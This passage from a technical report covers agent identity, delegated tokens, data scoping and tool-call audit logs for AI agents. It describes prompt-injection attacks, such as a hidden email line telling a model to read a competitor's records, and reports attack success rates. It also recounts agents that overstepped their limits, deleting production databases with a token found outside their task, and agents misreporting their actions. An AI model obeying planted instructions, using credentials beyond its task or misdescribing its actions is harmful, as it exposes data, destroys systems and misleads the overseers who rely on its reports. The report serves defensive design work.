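  "aud": "finance-tool-server",
  "scope": "orders:read payments:draft",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116200
}
```

The entries are called claims. The issuer ("iss") is the authorization server, the subject ("sub") is Priya, and the "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the program that is using her authority. The audience ("aud") is the one service that should accept the token. The scope limits what the token permits. The last two claims are the times of issue and expiry, ten minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. A signature, left out here, protects the token from changes.

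The difference appears in the database's records. The first line below comes from a workflow that signed in as Priya, and the second from one that used the token above.

```
09:04:12  user=priya.shah  action=create_draft  order=7731
09:04:12  user=priya.shah  actor=invoice-workflow  action=create_draft  order=7731
```

With the first line as evidence, Priya cannot show that she didn't type the payment herself, and an investigator would have no reason to suspect the workflow. The second line shows that the workflow acted with Priya's authority, but not whether she wanted this particular draft. South notes that clicking a button clearly grants permission, whereas agents have to infer what a user has authorised from loose material such as a forwarded email thread.

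The invoice workflow acts sometimes for the company and sometimes for a person. Ordinary code in the host application, not the model, should choose the credential based on what started the run and use it until the run ends. Otherwise, if a sales clerk asks for a friend's invoice to be paid early and the system refuses, the model could retry with the workflow's own credential and bypass the limits that delegation is meant to enforce.

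### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, defines as usable by anyone who has them. A thief who copies Priya's delegated token can act with her authority and under the workflow's name.

The main official guidance on this problem is Interagency Report 8587, which NIST and CISA published in final form on 15 September 2026. It covers signed tokens in general. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, NIST wants organisations to apply the same protections to AI agents but acknowledges that agents raise wider identity and access problems that the report leaves to later work. Compliance is voluntary.

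Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that access tokens should last no more than an hour and that services must reject expired ones. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), the draft of that guidance, advised shorter periods for riskier resources. The invoice workflow takes perhaps a minute to process each email, so a ten-minute token is more than long enough.

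Short lifetimes for access tokens do little if the thief also takes a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program trades for new access tokens. The draft recommended extra protection for refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, such as tying them to a registered machine and watching for signs of theft.

Every token must also name its intended audience, and a service must reject any token that doesn't name one. At the manufacturer, a token issued for the mail server would be useless at the finance server, even to an attacker who took over the mail server and collected every token sent to it. Services also have to check who signed the token. The report cites a case in which foreign attackers obtained a Microsoft signing key meant for consumer accounts and used it to forge tokens for government mailboxes. Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens, and the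 attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

Binding a token to its holder addresses theft more directly. *EPOP* (2026), another draft for an internet standard, describes the established method for web requests, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The workflow creates a key pair, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the workflow signs a short proof with the private key. A thief who finds the token in a file or message cannot produce the proof, but an intruder who controls the machine running the workflow may be able to, because the private key is also there.

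The final report's rule against writing tokens to logs also applies to tool-call logs. A log that stored complete requests would include those tokens, so attackers could steal credentials from it.

### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It passes information to each company's other systems, often a Salesforce customer database, using an OAuth token it keeps for each one. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens. Salesloft, which owns Drift, reported after an investigation by the security firm Mandiant that the intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it kept its source code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, without having to trick the chat model.

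In an advisory that month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. The stolen data included the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare wrote in September that it had found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material and replaced them.

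The case supports the argument about revocation, since withdrawing Drift's tokens left the customers' other connections to Salesforce working. But the tokens weren't withdrawn until twelve days after the theft began. Giving a workflow its own identity doesn't by itself reveal a theft, so the speed of revocation still depends on how quickly someone detects it.

A separate identity shows which credential acted, but not who was using it. Google reported that the attacker deleted some of the query jobs but that the logs survived, so customers could look up what the Drift connection had fetched. Those logs attributed the attacker's queries to Drift, so investigators needed other evidence, such as the network addresses that Google published, to identify the attacker.

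The audience check in Report 8587 would not have helped, because the attacker used the tokens at the services they were meant for. The report's one-hour token lifetime would probably have achieved little, since the tokens that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked included refresh tokens. Its token binding might have stopped the theft if Drift had kept the private keys where an intruder in its cloud environment could not use them. The damage depended on what each token permitted, which is a separate control.

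### Cases that strain the rule

Some agents start other agents. If the invoice workflow receives a 40-page contract with an unusual bill, it might start a sub-agent to read the contract and report the agreed price. Sub-agents like this may exist for only a few seconds, so they can't all be registered in advance. A sensible rule is to give a sub-agent its own identity when its permissions should differ from its parent's. The contract reader handles untrusted text and doesn't need to draft payments, so it should get its own identity with fewer permissions. A sub-agent that does the same work on the same data can use the parent's identity with a separate run number. A separate identity limits a sub-agent's access only if the sub-agent also runs in a separate process, because inside the parent's process it could reach the parent's credentials.

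Delegation gets harder in a chain, where each step should have fewer permissions than the last. OAuth Token Exchange allows one "act" claim inside another, so a token can list the contract reader, the invoice workflow and Priya. But under the standard, earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only, and services are not to base access decisions on them. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of several delegations. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to solve this.

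An agent on an employee's laptop usually runs under that employee's account. NIST warns that it can then impersonate the employee with all of the employee's access, and that local agents encourage people to leave fixed credentials in files. Attestation does little to tell the two apart, because the operating system reports the same identity for both. NIST suggests running the agent inside a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to which the company can then issue separate credentials. A laptop assistant that can't be set up this way shouldn't hold credentials for production systems. This will annoy developers, many of whom prefer to work locally, and employees who find the approved route slow will be tempted to paste in a password. NIST says of consumer agents that the secure path also has to be the easy one, and this applies to offices as well.

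With a vendor's agent, as in the Drift case, the customer can't inspect the machine or the program, so it must rely on the vendor's word about what is running. It can still give each vendor workflow a separate registration and separate tokens, and refuse requests from network addresses that the vendor has not declared. If the manufacturer bought its support workflow from a vendor that also offered invoice reading, the two workflows should not share a token. The vendor may resist because a single connection is simpler to support, but a customer that agrees to one should at least know that it is accepting a shared account.

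### What the standards still lack

Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. The first is verifying intent, or checking whether an agent's action matches what its principal wanted. The others concern accountability along chains of delegation, the integrity of an agent's identity, opaque and weakly enforced governance, and whether organisations can sustain the work. They describe the gaps as structural and argue that identity for agents "must be designed from first principles".

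That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They write that existing identity systems have collapsed under the weight of agents, yet they rate SPIFFE as production-ready and find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. South is less critical and concludes that OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent operates inside one organisation with a user present. It may fall short across organisations, in long unattended tasks, and when an agent serves several people with different permissions. Of the five gaps, verifying intent affects even a simple workflow like the manufacturer's, because a poisoned invoice passes every identity check.

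The Model Context Protocol still leaves much of the work of authorization to the companies that use it. Its first version had no authentication. It later adopted OAuth 2.1, and its specification now recommends a separate authorization server. A June 2025 revision required each tool server to reject tokens issued for other services and forbade it to pass a client's token on to the systems behind it, but authorization as a whole remained optional.

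South criticised the protocol's registration method, which let any program sign itself up as a client and receive credentials. This made connecting easy but produced large numbers of anonymous clients rather than named identities with owners. A November 2025 revision recommended instead that the client publish a description of itself at an address it controls. That ties the client to whoever runs the address, though not to a particular workflow. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues still rated the protocol a partial solution that leaves identity out of its scope by design.

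When South wrote, there was also no standard for the step from the tool server to the system behind it, so developers relied on custom arrangements. At the manufacturer, that step still uses the shared account's password, so the engineers have to create two database accounts and configure the tool server to select one based on the name in the token it has just checked.

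## Limits on the data and systems a workflow can reach

A separate identity changes the name the finance database records, but it does not reduce what the workflow can open. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers create an account for the invoice workflow and copy the shared account's permissions into it to avoid breaking anything. The new account can then read all 200,000 supplier records in the finance database, including orders, old invoices, contracts and bank details, just as the shared account could. A poisoned email could do as much damage as before, though the company would find out sooner which workflow was involved.

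Better credentials don't change this, as the Drift theft showed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 89 sources, likewise concludes that an agent with a sound identity can still misuse authority that is too broad.

Zero-trust data scoping limits a workflow to the few records its current task needs. For each request, a component outside the model decides which records the workflow may read or change and refuses access to everything else. The permission ends soon after the task does, whereas an ordinary database permission covers whole tables and lasts until somebody removes it.

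### One request, field by field

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call as a tuple, an ordered list of values, with seven fields:

```
(principals, operation, target, arguments, scope, context, provenance)
```

It is intended as a shared vocabulary, not formal logic, so it works best as a checklist of the information needed for a decision. The table fills in the checklist for the payment draft on Alder Paper's order 7731.

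| Field | What it holds | Value in this request |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | The chain of people and programs whose authority the call uses | Accounts department, then invoice workflow, run 8841 |
| Operation | What the call does | Create a payment draft |
| Target | What it acts on | Payment drafts in the finance database |
| Arguments | The details the model supplied | Supplier 2204 (Alder Paper), order 7731, £4,200, bank account ending 318 |
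| Scope | What the principals lent for this task | Read supplier 2204's records; draft payments against its open orders |
| Context | Time and state of the task | Token issued 09:00, expires 09:15; no draft yet for this order |
| Provenance | Where the content behind the request came from | Amount and bank account from the supplier's email |

Ordinary database permissions depend only on the last principal, the operation and the target. Broad permissions don't restrict a call's arguments, which can determine whether the call is harmful. An OAuth scope such as `email.send` lets a program send mail to any recipient, and whether a payment is harmful depends on the amount and the bank account.

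Ordinary code has to set the workflow's scope before the model reads the email, or the email's text could influence what the workflow can access. At the manufacturer, the host application looks up the sender's address in the supplier register, finds supplier 2204 and requests a 15-minute token for that supplier alone. Anyone can forge a sender's address, but if someone forges Alder Paper's, the workflow can still reach only Alder Paper's records. If the address isn't in the register, the host requests no token and passes the email to a clerk.

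Context includes the state of the task as well as the time. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the user has cancelled the task or the work is finished. Checking that no draft exists for order 7731 catches one such case, a repeated payment within the 15 minutes.

Provenance is the hardest field to use. The strictest rule would forbid untrusted text from influencing any payment, but every invoice is untrusted text, so the workflow could not pay anyone. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of this kind as the deepest open problem in the field. The manufacturer can avoid most of this problem because it already has the relevant orders and bank accounts on file. Its rule lets an email refer to those records but never add new ones.

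In simplified form, the policy looks like this:

```
allow read_record if
    token.workflow    == "finance/invoice-workflow"
    and now           <  token.expires
    and record.supplier == token.supplier

allow create_draft if
    token.workflow    == "finance/invoice-workflow"
    and now           <  token.expires
    and order.supplier  == token.supplier
    and order.status    == "open"
    and amount        <= order.amount_unpaid
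    and bank_account  == bank_account_on_file(token.supplier)
    and no draft is waiting for this order

refuse everything else
```

Now suppose the hidden line in Alder Paper's email tells the model to look up what a competitor charges. The model makes two calls, half a minute apart:

```
09:02:10  read_record  order=7731  supplier=2204  ALLOWED
09:02:41  read_record  order=6120  supplier=3310  REFUSED (supplier outside token)
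```

Both calls come from the right workflow, carry the same unexpired token and use a permitted operation. They differ only in the supplier number. The policy engine never reads the email, so its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the hidden line was.

| Arrangement | Supplier records within reach |
|---|---|
| Shared account | 200,000 |
| Own account with copied permissions | 200,000 |
| Own account limited to the two tables it needs | 90,000 |
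| 15-minute token for one supplier | 60 |

Alder Paper's 60 records are its entry in the supplier table and 59 orders. This limit applies only to a single run, but the host application requests a token for each email, so an attacker who took over the host could request tokens for one supplier after another. The token server can slow this by requiring an unprocessed email from each supplier and by capping the number of tokens it issues per hour. The manufacturer handles about 60 invoices a day, so a cap of 30 tokens an hour would rarely delay anyone. If other suppliers had about as many records as Alder Paper, the attacker would need 50 hours to read all 90,000 records.

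### The layers and what each one adds

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a system could enforce such a policy. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may find a way around it. It is hard to avoid a check close to the data, but the only information available there may be that the credential is valid.

They illustrate the difference with a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes to read the salary from the personnel system and then email it. A check that takes the whole task into account refuses both calls, even if it doesn't detect the attack, because the user gave permission only to read the calendar and because the requests come from untrusted text. A check at the mail service alone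 has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through.

An allow-list of tools prevents whole kinds of action. The invoice workflow's host offers the model three tools and rejects calls to any other, even if the model found the tool's name in an email. The list does not help if an approved tool can do too much. It also needs to record the approved version of each tool, because a tool can change after approval. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper about a gateway for checking tool calls, cites a mail tool called postmark-mcp, whose publisher shipped 15 clean releases before adding code that stole email.

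Limits on arguments narrow what an approved tool can do. The manufacturer's lookup tool could accept only a four-digit order number, and its mail tool could read only one mailbox. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) explains that a conventional gateway misses this because it permits or denies a route to a service, whereas decisions about an agent's access usually depend on the recipient, amount or class of record. Even with these limits, a free-text field such as a payment reference could carry a few characters of stolen data, so ordinary code should fill it with the order number.

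A row-level filter moves the check into the database, which adds a condition to every query on a table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the engineers could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE purchase_orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_supplier ON purchase_orders
  FOR SELECT TO invoice_workflow
  USING (supplier_id = current_setting('app.supplier')::int);
```

The tool server copies the supplier number from the token it has checked into the setting `app.supplier` at the start of each transaction, and the database filters orders by that setting. If a programmer later forgets to restrict a query to one supplier, the database still returns only Alder Paper's orders. However, a program that can send any command to the database can also change the setting, so the filter does not protect against a tool that lets the model write its own queries.

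Transaction-bound tokens contain the limits on their own use. The 15-minute token specifies a supplier. A tighter one could specify order 7731 and a maximum of £4,200, and work only once so that nobody could reuse it for another payment. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension of OAuth, gives clients a structured way to ask for such details. Macaroons, an older token design, let a holder add conditions to a token, so a workflow can pass a narrower copy to a sub-agent. The hard part is translating the task into these limits. "Pay this order" is easy to express as fields, but Surapani and colleagues find no shared vocabulary for a request such as "triage these tickets".

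A network allow-list limits which addresses the workflow's machine can connect to. For an invoice workflow, these might be the finance tool server, the mail server and the model's provider. If an attacker runs code on the machine, that code cannot send records directly to an unlisted server. But like a conventional gateway, the list controls connections but not their contents, so data can still leave through a permitted service such as mail.

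Isolated execution runs the agent in a container or sandbox with few files and tools. Without it, the agent may be able to reach restricted data by another route. Kodathala connected two agent programs to his gateway but left on their built-in tools for commands, files and web access. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Short of removing the credentials, his strongest remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and give it no access to the host machine's files. Isolation can stop a command that erases a disk, but it can't determine whether an email is part of the user's task.

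Secrets need separate protection because text in a model's input can end up in its output. Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents that starts a separate group of containers for each conversation. One container runs the agent, and others run its tool servers. Each has its own files and processes, and they can communicate only over a connection inside the group. The platform injects a secret only into the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never into the agent's. The model can ask the finance tool for order 7731, but the database password is in neither the model's input nor the files in the agent's container.

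Agyn also gives each agent a certificate when it starts and deletes the agent's network identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five minutes without activity. Its network policy denies any connection that an administrator has not permitted. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, compare its features with those of four other platforms but report no test against attackers. The design prevents only the theft of a secret. If the model requests the wrong record from the finance tool, the tool will use its password to fetch it unless one of the other limits blocks the request.

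The manufacturer need not build all of this at once. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools should start with identity, enforcement when a tool is called, and logs. For the invoice workflow, a short tool list and a restricted database account would take little work to set up, and a row-level filter would then do the most to reduce the data the workflow can reach.

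### Why the limits belong outside the model

Telling a model to ignore instructions in emails is easy, but it isn't enough. Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem by setting the command's structure before adding the user's text. This works because database commands have a strict grammar, so software can tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so the same solution doesn't work for emails.

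A model's refusal is therefore only probable, and an attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attackers adapted their methods to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced, while it worked on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen from 4.7% to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so the model resisted some attacks even when they were repeated. But sending invoices costs almost nothing, so a fraudster would accept much lower success rates.

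Extra instructions add little protection in the tests available, though one of these tests is very small. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a 2026 paper, tested a warning in the prompt of a tiny open model, and the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes longer campaigns against commercial models, in which the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed. A filter on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

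Newer models resist familiar attacks much better, but rewritten versions of those attacks can still succeed. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, resisted all 40 attacks drawn from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Another model then rewrote the attacks so that the malicious request stayed on the user's topic, altered the content of a permitted action and took effect only under a certain condition. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded.

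A fixed rule on the supplier number works the same way whatever the email contains. Even if the model proposes exactly the calls the attacker wants, the attacker gets at most what the rules and credentials allow, which is the workflow's reach. The company can work out that maximum in advance, even though nobody can list every email that might mislead a model. This holds only if every route to the data passes through the checks and the agent cannot change those checks, as Kodathala's experience with the built-in tools shows.

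Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells a control system for agents, add that even a perfectly aligned model needs limits, because its authority depends on how a company deploys it, not on its alignment. Their paper reports no measurements, but the two cases below support the point, since neither involved an attacker.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the production database even though he had told it to make no changes without his permission. Raj lists the incident in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* as a forerunner of the one at PocketOS in 2026.

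Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments, realistic copies for testing. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything, and noted that users could restore a whole project from backups.

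Most of these changes reduce what the agent can reach or make its mistakes reversible. Lemkin's instruction worked only if the model followed it. If an agent has credentials only for a development database, the same mistake destroys only test data. This protection ends when the agent has to alter the production database, for example to add a column for a new feature. Such a change should go through a separate credential and a person's approval.

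The database deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how a separation can fail. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent responded to a credential mismatch by looking for another token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains. Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that it carried "blanket authority" at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and that nobody at PocketOS knew this. The agent used it to delete the database in one call.

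The agent's later explanation was that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Landymore cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, and a model's description of its own reasons is weak evidence. The token's permissions don't depend on the explanation, though. A token restricted to domains could not have deleted a database, and an agent in a container without that file would not have found the token. PocketOS had a staging environment and had written safety rules into the agent's configuration. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and reports that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups. Railway later restored the data.

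### The aiAuthZ study

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, is a gateway that runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user's message is signed with a secret key, and the gateway ties the session to the user whose signature it verifies. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway checks whether that user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments stay within limits on file paths, web addresses, recipients and sizes, and whether there have been too many calls.

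To test it, Kodathala adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. He ran each attack five times on 15 models with different settings for randomness, and counted an attack as successful if the model made the dangerous call even once. Models that completed all eight attacks refused between three and eight of them, and the most expensive model refused four. With the gateway in place, no model's dangerous calls went through.

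That zero was to be expected, because Kodathala treated the caller in every test as someone other than the agent's owner, and each attack needed a tool that the rules reserved for the owner. He acknowledges that a rule forbidding a tool will obviously block it, and argues that the useful finding is that the outcome was the same for every model. The test does not cover the manufacturer's main worry, a poisoned email that acts through a user who is allowed to use the tool.

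Kodathala's comparison on case studies gives better evidence about how the controls combine. *Agents of Chaos* contains 11 cases, and he judged nine to be within the gateway's purpose. The full set of rules blocked all nine. Limits on arguments without a check on the user's identity blocked four, because the other five involved an impostor using a tool that its owner could legitimately use. Delegation tokens, which check identity but don't limit arguments, blocked none. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two rival designs rather than running the original code, so the results compare types of control, not products.

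The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision, while a call to the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. A gateway on another machine would also add network time, but the delay would still be small. Blocked work was a bigger problem. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala allowed payments only to known recipients. The two models he tested already resisted the attack without any defence, and the gateway cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. He concedes that the gateway was a net loss for one of the models on that test.

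Kodathala designed the system, wrote its rules, chose the attacks and measured the results. He has released the code and reported the unfavourable banking result, which counts in his favour. He did not compare the gateway with rival systems on a shared test.

### Outside tests of other systems

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system from another research group that checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments. They used a small open model on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and general office tasks, and repeated the study three times. With Progent, average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, because Progent uses a model to write and update its rules.

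The averages hide differences between types of task that matter when choosing where to apply such limits. In banking, successful attacks fell from 19.0% to 1.9%, and the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with or without Progent. On Slack tasks, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. In general office tasks, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5% with no measurable gain in protection, because no attack succeeded even without a defence. An agent that pays bills is closer to the manufacturer's workflow than one that answers any request in a chat channel. However, the study tested eight tasks in each area with a weak model and has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues did not help build Progent, but their company, LaunchSafe, makes security tools on the same principle.

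CaMeL, a stricter design by researchers at Google and elsewhere, was less useful. It plans from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence the plan, then tracks where each piece of data came from. On the 40 rewritten attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, it reduced successful attacks from seven to one, but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 tasks. An organisation would be unlikely to accept that completion rate for general office work, whatever the gain in security.

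### Harm inside the limits

Access limits cannot stop a workflow from misusing the access it needs. Kodathala acknowledges that his own gateway lets a permitted tool run with permitted arguments, and that if planted text triggers a call under the signed-in user's authority, only the limits on arguments and rates constrain it. Access limits also do not stop the model from writing misleading text. A poisoned invoice could lead it to falsely tell the clerk that the warehouse has confirmed a delivery.

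The limits let the company calculate a worst case. Suppose Alder Paper has three open orders worth £9,600 in total. However badly an email misleads the model, the run can draft at most £9,600, payable to the account on file, and a clerk must release it. The run can read 60 records and has no tool for sending them outside the company. If the company finds that worst case unacceptable, it can narrow the token to a single order. With the shared account, the worst case included access to every customer record and email sent in the company's name.

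The support workflow is harder to restrict because it must read a customer's details and also write to customers. If each token is tied to the signed-in customer, a malicious message can reach only the sender's own records. This doesn't work for customers who haven't signed in, so the workflow should answer only general questions from them.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

A company can write tight rules only if it knows what the task requires, and people use agents partly for tasks whose steps they can't predict. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that earlier tests hid this problem. In AgentDojo, for example, only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. Outside text in these tasks sometimes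 contains instructions the agent needs, such as a prompt to log in before checkout.

In tests of ten defences, almost all proved either insecure or too restrictive. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on the initial plan. Progent did too, because it had difficulty assigning accurate permissions across a larger set of tools, about 33 per task compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

These results are a strong argument against relying on automatically generated limits for a general assistant, but they apply less to a workflow that does one job 1,200 times a month. For a general assistant, software has to work out suitable rules for each new task, whereas the manufacturer's engineers can write the rules once, run them against last year's invoices and see what would have failed. The rules would mostly fail on unusual invoices, such as one from a supplier that has just merged with another,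 and a clerk can handle those.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose using refusals to decide which rules to add. When an agent attempts an action that no rule covers, the system refuses it, and an operator reviews the refusal and decides whether to write a rule. The first such task therefore fails, though later ones may succeed. That is tolerable for a late invoice but not for an agent handling an outage at night, which needs emergency permissions agreed in advance.

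A quicker alternative is to start with narrow permissions and let the agent request more when it needs them, which the Model Context Protocol now supports. The protection then depends on who grants the request. If a model decides, an attacker can try to persuade that model too. Narisetty and colleagues tried this on Progent by disguising a malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the model updating the rules would permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, a lower rate than the ordinary attack, but the researchers say their attack may have been weak. For payments, it is safer for fixed code or a person to grant the extra permission.

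### Permitted records that reveal more together

Several requests can each be acceptable but together reveal too much. For example, the manufacturer might give a purchasing assistant access to order prices, delivery dates and the names of new parts. None of these is very sensitive alone, but a competitor who saw them together could work out which product the company plans to launch and when. Statisticians have known for decades that a series of harmless-looking database queries can similarly expose one person's data. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem of combined access the least solved part of agent authorization. They rated ten families of controls against it and found that none offered more than partial coverage.

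The one-supplier token helps the invoice workflow because no single run can combine records from different suppliers. That protection fails if the agent's memory persists between runs, so the manufacturer should start each run with no memory of earlier ones. A rule can also depend on earlier events in a run, for example by refusing all outside messages once the agent has opened a confidential file. Neither measure suits a workflow whose purpose is to combine data, such as a monthly report on spending across all suppliers. The manufacturer could give that workflow monthly totals calculated by ordinary code, without access to individual orders.

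## What a tool-call log must record

Access limits cap the damage a workflow can do, but a payment can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The manufacturer then has to find out how the mistake happened and whether it affected other payments. A tool-call log is an audit log with one record for each call the model proposes, including calls that the policy blocks and calls that fail. Software outside the model, usually the gateway or tool server that handles the calls, writes the records.

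### Error logs, transcripts and stated reasoning

Most companies already keep records that resemble a tool-call log. One is the application error log, which records failures such as a dropped connection or a rejected password. It has no entry for a payment that goes through for the wrong amount, because the software did not fail.

A transcript contains the model's input and output, including the tool calls the model proposed. It is the best evidence of what the model had read, but it can't prove that a call ran, because other software carries out the calls. Suppose the support workflow proposes one apology email, and the host application sends the request twice because the mail server is slow to answer. The customer receives two emails, but the transcript contains only one proposed call.

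Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and most will explain an action afterwards if asked. These accounts prove only what the model wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can misrepresent their actions, and recommends independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators a lead. If the model wrote that a supplier had changed banks, for example, they would know to check the supplier's email first.

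A tool-call log can prove which request reached the gateway, what the gateway decided and what the tool returned. It can't show why the model made the request, and it omits any call that bypassed the gateway.

### One complete record

This invented record covers the payment draft for Alder Paper's order 7731, which was step 4 of run 8841.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:03:05Z",
  "run": 8841,
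  "step": 4,
  "task": "process invoice in email 55021",
  "workflow": "finance/invoice-workflow",
  "on_behalf_of": "accounts department",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09-15",
  "prompt": "revision 14",
  "tool": "create_draft 2.3.0",
  "read_before": ["email 55021", "order 7731"],
  "inputs": {"supplier": 2204, "order": 7731,
             "amount": 4200, "account_ending": "318"},
  "policy": {"revision": 41, "rule": "create_draft",
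             "decision": "allow"},
  "result": "success, draft 20388",
  "side_effect": "payment_drafts: row 20388 added"
}
```

| Field | Question it helps an investigator answer |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the call happen, and was its token still valid? |
| Run and step | What happened before and after this call? |
| Task | What had the company asked the workflow to do? |
| Workflow, on behalf of | Which program acted, and with whose authority? |
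| Model, prompt and tool versions | What exactly was running, and which other runs used it? |
| Read before | Which material could have influenced the call? |
| Inputs | What did the model ask the tool to do? |
| Policy | Which version of which rule allowed or refused the call? |
| Result | What did the tool return to the model? |
| Side effect | What changed in the company's systems? |

A tool-call log needs step numbers because clocks on different machines show different times. If the database's clock runs 40 seconds slow, sorting the log by time could put the new draft before the request that created it.

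The numbers also reveal gaps. In step 3 of this run, a hidden line in the email prompted an attempt to read a competitor's order, which was refused. The final payment was correct, so a log that left out refusals would contain no sign of the attempted manipulation.

The task and "on behalf of" fields close what Surapani and colleagues call the attribution gap, the class of calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because these pass every check and look legitimate. When an employee makes the request, the "on behalf of" field holds the employee's name, which the gateway copies from the delegated token along with its "act" claim. The host application should fill in the task, as it does the token's scope, so that a poisoned email can't change the stated purpose of the call.

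Surapani and colleagues list seven kinds of information for an audit log: the intent behind the call, its authorization context, its inputs, its outputs, the state of any delegation, the policy decision, and links to the material the call drew on. The record above covers all seven and adds versions and side effects.

A hash can identify some versions exactly. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the weights for a model and a hash of the system prompt for an agent's set-up. A company that rents its model can't hash the weights, so it has to rely on the version name the provider reports. It should log the version that answered rather than a general name such as "latest", which the provider can switch to a new model overnight. Tool descriptions need versions too because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, a changed description alters what an agent does without any change to code. They also give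 each definition of an action a permanent version number and store it with the decision, so that an investigator doesn't judge an old payment by a rule the company wrote later.

The host fills the "read before" field with everything the model had read in the run before it chose £4,200, because no software can tell which sentence led to that choice. The list therefore includes whatever influenced the model, along with material that had no influence. Surapani and colleagues rate such links as the most expensive part of the log to store and search. The list has two entries for an invoice, but for an agent that searched thousands of documents it could be longer than the rest of the record.

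The result a tool returns may not match its side effects. A tool server might create a draft payment and then lose its connection, so the model receives a timeout even though the payment is waiting for the clerk. The gateway should therefore log the request and the decision before the call runs, and add the result afterwards. If a record has no result, the company knows to check the database. The log should take the side effect from the database's report of the change, since the tool's message to the model may be wrong.

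### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Writing every field by hand for every tool is slow, and each team would choose different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for programs to report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and a trace links the spans of one run. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the field names.

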